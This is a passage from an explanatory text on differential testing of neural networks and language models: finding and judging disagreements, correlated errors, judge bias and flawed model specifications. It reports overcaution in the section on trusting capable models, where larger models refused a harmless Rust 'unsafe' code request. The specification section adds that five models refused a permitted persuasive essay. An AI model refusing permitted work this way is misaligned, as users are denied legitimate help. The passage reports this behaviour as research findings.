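*RobOT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) replaces coverage with the training loss. It prefers test inputs with a high loss and estimates whether the loss could still rise within the allowed distance of the seed. Suppose that the loss increases as f falls, and that each coordinate may change by up to 0.1 from the seed (1.5, 0.5). At (1.5, 0.45), f can still fall by 0.1, so the search continues. At (1.5, 0.4), f can't fall any further, so the search has converged. *RobOT* reports that retraining on these inputs increased robustness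 against gradient attacks by 67.02%, which was 50.65% better than DeepGini, an earlier method for choosing test inputs. *RobOT* needs the true label of each seed, so it does not solve the oracle problem by itself.

### In defence of coverage

Pei and colleagues included coverage in the objective to make the tests more varied, and they found some evidence that it does. In three MNIST runs, adding the neuron term raised the average total pixel change between the generated images and their seeds from 238 to 283, from 195 to 253 and from 171 to 183. The number of disagreements fell by 10 to 14 per cent. They considered this acceptable because tiny changes to one failing image can produce any number of further failures with the same cause. However, an image that is further from its seed doesn't necessarily reveal a different kind of error.

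Other researchers have tried to improve the measure. DeepGauge, for example, divides the range of each neuron's output during training into sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. Neural Coverage (NLC), from 2023, measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together, without using thresholds or sections. Its developers reported that it outperformed earlier criteria.

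Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, object that NLC lacks basic properties of a coverage measure. If two tests give a neuron the values 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with the values 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the larger suite includes every test in the smaller one. NLC's developers suggested ignoring any test that lowers the value, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. In this example, the final value is 62.5 if the tests with 5 and −5 come first, because all four then count, and 100 if they come last. In Kim et al.'s experiments, changing the order lowered NLC by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop. Simple neuron coverage has none of these problems, because a neuron counts as covered once any test has activated it.

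Input coverage may be more useful than neuron coverage. Kim and colleagues describe Input Distribution Coverage, which uses a generative model to represent each image as a short list of features and counts how many combinations of features the tests include. They report that this measure correlates strongly with fault detection. It doesn't need access to the weights of the model under test.

### Fuzzing and black-box generation

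Fuzzers, a standard tool for testing ordinary software, make random changes to inputs and keep those that cause new behaviour as starting points for further changes. *TensorFuzz* (2018) brought coverage-guided fuzzing to neural networks. It treats an input as new if the activations it produces are far from those of earlier inputs. DeepHunter, another fuzzer, uses neuron coverage and the DeepGauge criteria. According to Ma and colleagues, DeepHunter raises coverage, but its developers did not show that it selects better inputs for testing or retraining.

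Random changes move a network's score only weakly if the network has many inputs. Suppose a score depends on 784 pixels with weights of equal magnitude, and a search may change each pixel by r. A gradient step changes every pixel in the helpful direction, so the effects add up to 784 times the effect of one pixel. If the search raises or lowers each pixel at random, most of the effects cancel, and the total is typically about √784 = 28 times the effect of one pixel. A black-box tester has no gradients, so it needs another way to choose promising directions.

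Recent methods take these directions from a generative model. An encoder turns an image into a compact list of numbers, its latent representation, and a decoder turns such a list back into an image. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Duan, Dwyer and Yang, 2026) presents one such tool, LATTE. It takes a seed image on which two models agree and an image from another class, called the anchor. It then moves the seed's latent representation part of the way towards the anchor's and decodes the result.

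The same idea works on the running example without an encoder. Both networks assign (1.5, 0.7) to A and (1.5, 0) to B. The midpoint is (1.5, 0.35), where f = −0.05 and g = 0.10, so the networks disagree. The method doesn't need a gradient because any path between the two original points crosses both networks' boundaries, but it finds a disagreement only if it picks a point between those boundaries.

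Duan and colleagues compared LATTE with SINVAD and CIT4DNN, two other methods that search a latent space. SINVAD was originally a method for testing a single model, and CIT4DNN generates inputs that cover many combinations of latent features. Each method produced 10,000 images for each pair of models. The table shows how many of these images the two models disagreed on, averaged over ten runs.

| Dataset | SINVAD | CIT4DNN | LATTE |
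|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 264 | 718 | 2,756 |
| Fashion MNIST | 676 | 2,696 | 4,726 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 738 | 2,463 | 4,991 |

The two MNIST classifiers have accuracies of 99.04% and 98.67%, so they disagree on at most 2.29% of ordinary test images. LATTE raised this rate to 27.6%. Its disagreements also involved a wider range of class pairs than those of the other methods, even when the comparison used equal numbers of disagreements. All three methods took 8 to 15 seconds for 10,000 images, excluding the time to train the generative model.

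The comparison covers complete tools with different generative models, so the difference in results may not come from the search alone. It also includes no gradient attack. LATTE can move a seed up to halfway towards an image of another class. An image halfway between an 8 and a 9 may have no correct label, so two good models could reasonably differ on it. The authors measured the distance between generated images and their seeds only in tests of single models, where LATTE's images stayed closer to their seeds than those of the competing methods.

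Black-box generation has a practical advantage for a model that changes often. *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025) points out that white-box tests depend on the weights, so testers have to regenerate them for every version. Black-box tests depend only on the data and stay usable until the data change.

No generator is best for all models and datasets. *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators*, a 2025 comparison, found that 90.0% of the tests from DeepFault, which targets suspicious neurons, caused misclassifications on CIFAR-10, but only 1.0% did on a dataset of simpler images. A result for one pair of models on one dataset does not reliably predict which tool will work on another.

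### Finding disagreements between near-identical models

Disagreements become harder to find as two models become more alike. Pei and colleagues measured this by training variants of LeNet-1 and comparing each with the original. The table shows the average number of steps DeepXplore needed to reach the first disagreement, over 100 seeds.

| Difference between the two networks | Steps |
|---|---|
| 1 training image | none found in 1,000 |
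| 100 training images | 616 |
| 10,000 training images | 257 |
| 5 rounds of training | 454 |
| 40 rounds of training | 210 |
| 1 filter per convolutional layer | 70 |
| 4 filters per convolutional layer | 19 |

In the running example, if the altered weight in g were 0.99 instead of 0.9, the strip of disagreement at x1 = 1.5 would be ten times thinner. A gradient step from (1.5, 0.5) would land in the strip only if the step size were between 0.0625 and about 0.066. Shorter steps make the strip easier to hit, but the search needs more of them to reach it.

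The objective can also be a problem when f and g are nearly the same. Their gradients are then nearly the same too, so the gradient of g − λ1·f is close to (1 − λ1) times the gradient of f, which almost vanishes when λ1 = 1. Pei and colleagues used λ1 = 1 for MNIST, which may have slowed the search in the experiment above, although their objective used confidences, whose gradients cancel less exactly. For a compressed copy, a larger λ1 or a plain attack on one of the networks is safer.

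Engineers who quantise or prune a network need to find inputs on which the compressed network disagrees with the original. *TensorFuzz* includes a search for disagreements between a network and its quantised copy. Verifiers for network pairs can also produce such inputs, as counterexamples when an equivalence proof fails. On pruned MNIST networks, α,β-CROWN found more counterexamples than VeryDiff, probably because it runs gradient attacks first. For testers who care about the predicted class, violations of top-1 equivalence are a better target than violations of ε-equivalence.

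### Generative models and predicted disagreement

Models that generate text or images have no fixed set of classes, and two good answers to the same question rarely match word for word, so *PromptSplit* (2026) compares answers by meaning. It converts prompts and outputs into lists of numbers that are close together for similar content, and uses statistics of these lists to find the kinds of prompt on which two models differ most. The paper tests the method on four language models (Llama 3.2, Gemma 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3) and three image generators. The method uses an existing collection of prompts, so it can't find disagreements on topics missing from that collection.

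*Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* (2026) trains a predictor to estimate how much a group of models will disagree on an input, using only one model's internal representation of that input. The predictions closely matched the measured disagreement for three types of encoder, and the method also worked with different starting models and different groups. A tester could save computing time by using such a predictor to decide which inputs to run through all the models. But the study measured disagreement between the models' internal representations, and two models can represent an image differently and still assign it to the same class.

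## Judging what a disagreement or an agreement shows

The small network f classifies the point (1, 0.35) as B, and g classifies it as A. If the point has one correct class, exactly one of them is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. With more than two classes, both can be wrong. Ahuja and colleagues call this one of the main problems of differential testing. Some disagreements involve no error, because the input makes no sense or both classes are acceptable. Agreement is even harder to interpret, since two models can make the same mistake.

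### From a disagreement to a decision

A tester can work through disagreements in this order:

1. Check that the input is valid.
2. Check whether more than one answer is acceptable.
3. Find the right answer by majority vote or by asking an expert.
4. Group the disagreements that have the same cause.
5. Retrain the model or report the fault.

An input is valid if the system could receive it in use and it has a right answer. If x1 and x2 are quantities that always lie between 0 and 2, it doesn't matter that f and g disagree at (1000, 0). Some generated images, such as blends of two digits, may have no right label. A tester can automatically discard inputs that look unlike the training data, but this also removes rare but real inputs, such as a road in thick fog, and the model may fail on those. Recorded data can be invalid too. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues,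 2026), six language models labeled transcripts of tutoring sessions. Some transcripts mixed up the student and the tutor or contained transcription errors, and models may disagree about a line simply because it is garbled.

Some tasks have more than one acceptable answer. Two steering angles one degree apart may both be safe, so testers of driving models need to allow for small differences. In the tutoring transcripts, the experts accepted more than one label for 6.1% of the utterances, but the accuracy figures use only the first label recorded, so a model that chose another accepted label was counted as wrong. Testers can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real error as a matter of taste, especially if the rules for a good answer are vague.

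A majority vote needs at least three models. Suppose three binary classifiers are each wrong on 10% of inputs, independently of one another. The majority is then wrong on only 2.8% of all inputs. But the tester needs the vote when the classifiers disagree, which happens on 27% of inputs, and the majority is wrong on 10% of those.

A majority vote is weaker evidence of the correct class if the models are related. Let the third network be h = 10·f, which always chooses the same class as f. The majority among f, g and h is then always f's answer, whether or not f is right. DeepXplore's search causes a similar problem. It tries to change only one model's answer, so the majority usually keeps the seed's class, even if the search has darkened the image so much that this label no longer applies.

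Trusting the most capable model instead of the majority isn't safe either. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) describes a request for code that uses "unsafe" types, a standard feature of the programming language Rust. The larger models refused it, while smaller ones recognised it as harmless.

Testers often use another language model as a judge, but its verdicts can change between runs. In the database-migration tests in *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026), a judge changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items, even at temperature 0. Experts are usually more reliable but slower, and they also disagree. The two experts in the tutoring project met weekly to discuss their differences and set aside the cases they couldn't settle.

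The number of disagreements overstates the number of faults. For example, every disagreement between f and g comes from the same altered weight. Testers of image classifiers can group disagreements by the pair of classes involved. For text, Zhang and colleagues compared prompts by meaning, as *PromptSplit* does, and repeatedly picked the prompt farthest from those already chosen, with extra weight for strong disagreement. This left 43,960 prompts on which twelve models disagreed strongly. Grouping by similarity can hide a separate fault because, as the paper notes, prompts on similar topics may still lead to different behaviour. If experts will decide the right answers, showing them a few disagreements from each group saves time.

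Retraining on labels from a vote also trains the model on the majority's mistakes. It makes the models more alike too, so later comparisons reveal less. Even when the labels are right, the gain may be modest. Ahuja and colleagues note that DeepXplore's method reached an accuracy of 98.96% on MNIST, 0.95 percentage points below the best model. Inputs used for retraining can no longer serve as an independent test, so checking the new model requires fresh ones. Reporting a disagreement is better than retraining on it if someone else maintains the model, or if the fault lies in the instructions that the models follow.

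### Why agreement is weaker evidence

If two binary classifiers are each wrong on 10% of inputs and their errors are independent, the second is right on 90% of the inputs that the first gets wrong, and the two disagree on each of these. If the second classifier instead shares 60% of the first one's errors, disagreements reveal only the other 40%.

| Share of inputs | Independent errors | 60% of errors in common |
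|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 86% |
| Only the first wrong | 9% | 4% |
| Only the second wrong | 9% | 4% |
| Both wrong | 1% | 6% |
| Disagreements | 18% | 8% |

The classifiers in both pairs are equally inaccurate, but the pair with common errors looks better because it disagrees less than half as often. When the independent pair agrees, its answer is wrong 1.2% of the time (1 in 82). For the other pair, the figure is 6.5% (6 in 92).

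For two classes, the average error rate of the two models is

half the disagreement rate + the share of inputs on which both are wrong

This gives 9% + 1% for the first pair and 4% + 6% for the second. A tester without labels can measure only the first term. A disagreement rate of 8% therefore means that the average error rate is at least 4%, but it sets no useful upper limit. Testing more unlabelled inputs makes the measured disagreement rate more precise but does not help measure the errors that both models make.

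Two classifiers can share errors even if neither influenced the other. Suppose that 20% of inputs are hard, and that each classifier is wrong on half of these and right on all the others, so each has an error rate of 10%. If the classifiers err independently on the hard inputs, both are wrong on a quarter of them, or 5% of all inputs. They have half their errors in common because the same inputs are hard for both.

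### Programs that failed together

Software engineers faced this problem long before neural networks became common. In N-version programming, several people separately write a program from the same specification. The system runs all the versions and uses the majority's answer. The method depends on the versions failing on different inputs.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently, using 27 versions written at two universities. According to Ganssle, who edits a newsletter on embedded systems, the researchers ran one million tests on each version and rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) describes the individual versions as extremely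 reliable, but several versions failed on the same input substantially more often than independence would predict. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), a few types of fault caused most of these joint failures.

Programs written independently can still fail together because their programmers misread the same ambiguous sentence in a specification, choose the same design, or reason in similar ways. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) lists these causes and examines whether programs written by twelve language models also fail together.

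Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one problem their programmers had solved. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of misdescribing it. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming that program versions fail independently when the system must almost never fail.

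Voting can still help when errors overlap, as later work by Hatton showed for N-version systems. Suppose three classifiers are each wrong on 10% of inputs, all three fail on the same 6%, and no two share any other errors. The majority vote is then wrong on 6% of inputs, which is better than the 10% of a single classifier but more than twice the 2.8% expected if errors were independent.

### Shared errors in language models

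Language models often learn from similar text, so their errors may overlap too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. They used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if models pick wrong options at random |
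|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

This 60% differs from the 60% in the example of two classifiers, which was the chance that the second model is wrong at all when the first is. Two wrong answers are always the same when there are only two classes, but they can differ when there are four options, and comparing the models then reveals the error. On Helm, the wrong answers differed in 40% of joint errors, compared with 67% if the models had picked among the wrong options at random.

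Random choice is a low baseline for how often two models make the same error, because one wrong option is often more plausible than the others. Mistakes in the answer key also raise the measured rate of shared errors, because two models that both give the right answer are then counted as making the same error. This affects accurate models most, since they make few real errors.

Models from the same company or with the same base architecture had more errors in common. On the HuggingFace data, sharing a company raised the rate of identical wrong answers by about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by about 8. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer in 99.87% of the cases where both were wrong, although the researchers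 knew of no public link between them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two accurate models agree often just because both are usually right, so the measure has to subtract the agreement that independent models would show. A simple version, called error consistency, is

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

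For the two classifiers with 10% error, the expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The independent pair agrees on exactly 82% of inputs, so k is 0. The pair with common errors agrees on 92%, so k is 0.10/0.18 = 0.56.

Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement, because it records only whether each model was right. The paper's measure, CAPA, counts them as disagreement. CAPA also uses the probability each model gives every option, so two models that narrowly prefer different options still count as similar.

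Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models of similar accuracy from other developers. On two sets of questions, CAPA rose strongly with accuracy. The difficulty of the questions explained little of this, and the trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Both papers use models from early 2025 or before, so they don't show how much today's leading models have in common. If the trend has continued, agreement between two leading models is weaker evidence now than it was then.

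Shared errors also distort a judge model's scores, because a judge that would give the same wrong answer as another model marks that answer as correct. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underestimated stronger ones. In one of Goel and colleagues' tests, the judge Qwen2.5-72B rated 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama was more accurate, scoring 51% against the smaller Qwen model's 41%. Across nine judges, models that were more similar to the judge received higher scores even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

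### Spotting wrong answers without labels

A language model can be confident in a wrong answer, and its own uncertainty then can't be used to detect the error. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) check an answer with a second model, the verifier. It computes how likely each token of the answer is, given the question and the preceding tokens, without generating any text itself.

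The first of their two scores is cross-model perplexity:

exp(−(ln p_1 + … + ln p_T)/T)

Here p_1 to p_T are the probabilities that the verifier gives to the T tokens of the answer. A two-token answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 has a score of 1.2. With probabilities 0.5 and 0.02, the score is 10, which suggests an error. The second score, cross-model entropy, measures how widely the verifier spreads its probability over possible tokens at each position, whichever token the answer contains.

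Gorbett and Jana tested the scores on multiple-choice questions (MMLU), trivia questions with and without a supporting text (TriviaQA) and school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a random wrong answer gets a higher score than a random right one. Random scores would give 0.5. The figures are averages over pairs of models whose accuracy differed by more than 5 percentage points.

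| Method | MMLU | TriviaQA with text | TriviaQA without text | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.761 | 0.623 |
| Cross-model entropy | 0.628 | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.621 |
| Asking the verifier if the answer is right | 0.518 | 0.510 | 0.526 | 0.603 |
| Comparing with the verifier's own answer | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.898 |
| Semantic entropy (ten answers from the first model) | 0.611 | 0.747 | 0.804 | 0.728 |

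Plain disagreement between two written answers did better than either new score on every test, and by a wide margin on mathematics. But it requires the verifier to write its own answer, which takes much more computation than reading one, so the new scores are most useful as a first filter to select answers for a closer check.

Cross-model perplexity improves on the first model's own entropy in some tasks but not in others. On MMLU, its average AUROC over all pairs was 0.727, compared with 0.595 for the model's own entropy. On trivia without a supporting text, the model's own entropy was slightly better, at 0.779 against 0.750.

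The verifier's perplexity can fail to flag an error when the verifier makes the same mistake as the first model. In one pair of 7-billion-parameter models with almost equal accuracy on trivia questions that came with a text, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.42, worse than guessing, while the first model's own entropy had 0.847. Perplexity can also be high for a right answer that the verifier would have worded differently. All seven models in the study had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the scores may be lower for leading models if their errors overlap more.

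### When the instructions are at fault

Developers of language models publish specifications, documents that describe how their models should behave. Zhang and colleagues used disagreement between models to look for flaws in these documents. They took a list of 3,307 values, such as "diplomatic cooperation", and had language models write more than 300,000 requests that each put two of them in conflict. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI then responded to the requests.

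Another model rated each response from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each of the two values. The researchers took the standard deviation of the twelve ratings for each value and used the larger one as the disagreement score. A score of at least 1.5 counted as high, which means at least two models were 3 or more points apart.

The researchers then checked responses from five OpenAI models against OpenAI's specification. A response failed if at least two of three judge models labeled it non-compliant or ambiguous. Each row of the table covers 1,000 requests.

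| Requests | At least one of the five models failed | All five failed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The paper's headline result, that violations are 5 to 13 times as frequent, refers to requests on which all five models failed. The factor of 5 comes from comparing 5.1% with 1.1%. The factor of 13 comes from comparing the requests with the most and the least disagreement, on which all five models failed 9.7% and 0.7% of the time.

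When five models respond in very different ways, at least one response will probably be acceptable. If all five fail, every option may violate the specification. Zhang and colleagues found this kind of conflict between the instruction to assume that users have good intentions and the limits on dangerous information. Answering a request could break the limits, while refusing it could mean treating a legitimate researcher as a threat.

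The failure rates depend heavily on the judges. One judge flagged 48.1% of a set of responses, while the other two flagged 35.5% and 36.5%. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.42, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If one judge's objection had been enough for a failure, all five models would have failed on 49.4% of the requests with the most disagreement, instead of 9.7%. The increase in failure rates with disagreement is therefore better supported than any single rate. The requests were written to force difficult choices, so the rates don't apply to everyday use.

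Some disagreements were not violations. When a user asked how to build tools for self-defence, all five models refused to explain how to make a firearm. Some suggested safer alternatives and others only refused, but the judges accepted every response. Models could also agree and still violate the specification, and a search for disagreements would have missed the case in which all five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good. The paper counts this refusal as a violation because under the specification no topic is off limits.

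### Directing experts to disputed cases

He and colleagues used disagreement to decide where experts should spend their time. Two education specialists had written a codebook, a set of instructions for sorting what tutors say into 30 categories. Six language models from different companies used its first version to label 6,595 utterances. The researchers measured disagreement by the entropy of the six votes, divided by its maximum. The score is 0 if all six models choose the same label and 1 if all choose different ones. A split of three, two and one gives 0.56.

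The researchers then tried several ways to improve the codebook and measured how well the six models, combined, matched the experts' labels on 4,032 other utterances:

| Codebook | Expert time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First version | – | 53.4% |
| Revised by a language model alone | none | 53.1% |
| Model's revisions checked by experts (better of two versions) | 0.9 hours each | 53.7% |
| Experts answered questions about disputed cases (best of four versions) | 3.0 hours each | 60.5% |
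| Experts labelled disputed cases and gave reasons | 2.8 hours each | 64.9% |
| Experts' own final version | six months of work | 57.8% |

When a language model revised the codebook without experts, it had information on where the six models disagreed, but this did not show which side was right. The codebook improved substantially only when experts made that judgment, and the largest gains were on the categories with the most disagreement.

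The three hours don't replace the six months of work, because the two experts had already finished their own codebook and knew the material well by the time of the experiment. All three methods that involved experts used disagreement to choose the cases, so the comparison doesn't show how much worse randomly chosen cases would have been. The study covers one project with two experts.

### Choosing the models to compare

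Models with different developers, training data or architectures are less likely to share an error, so their disagreements expose more of their errors. A study by He and colleagues found that labels varied much more between companies than between models from one company. Asking a model to imitate different experts produced little variation. However, using models from different companies does not guarantee independent errors, and Goel and colleagues suggest that changing the architecture alone may not be enough either.

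The second model does not always have to be stronger than the first. The best pair that Gorbett and Jana highlight on MMLU consists of two 7-billion-parameter models from different families, and cross-model perplexity has an AUROC of 0.896 for this pair. On trivia questions with a supporting text, however, a stronger verifier helped, presumably because the verifier needs to have learned facts that the first model hasn't.

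If the comparison model is much weaker than the model under test, many disagreements are just the comparison model's errors. Suppose the model under test is wrong on 10% of inputs and the two models' errors are independent. If the comparison model is also wrong on 10%, half of the disagreements are errors of the model under test. If the comparison model is wrong on 30%, the two models disagree on 34% of inputs, and about one in five disagreements is an error of the model under test. A reviewer would then read nearly twice as many inputs and find fewer of the tested model's errors.

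More varied models also produce more harmless differences, because developers make different choices about tone, caution and priorities. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, Claude models more often stressed ethical responsibility, while OpenAI's models more often stressed efficiency. Comparing models that follow the same specification removes some of these differences. OpenAI's five models all failed on 5.1% of the requests where they disagreed with one another, compared with 3.6% of the requests where the full set of twelve models disagreed.

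The choice of comparison model depends on the purpose. To test a compressed model, engineers should compare it with the original, since any change in behaviour is of interest. This comparison can't find errors that the original already made, so finding those requires a model that wasn't derived from the original. To find unclear instructions, engineers can compare several models trained on the same instructions.

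A small labelled sample shows whether a pair is suitable. It has to include inputs on which the models agree, because the models' shared errors are found only there. An expert who checked 200 answers on which the two classifiers with 10% error agreed would find about 13 errors if the classifiers shared 60% of their errors, but only two or three if their errors were independent.
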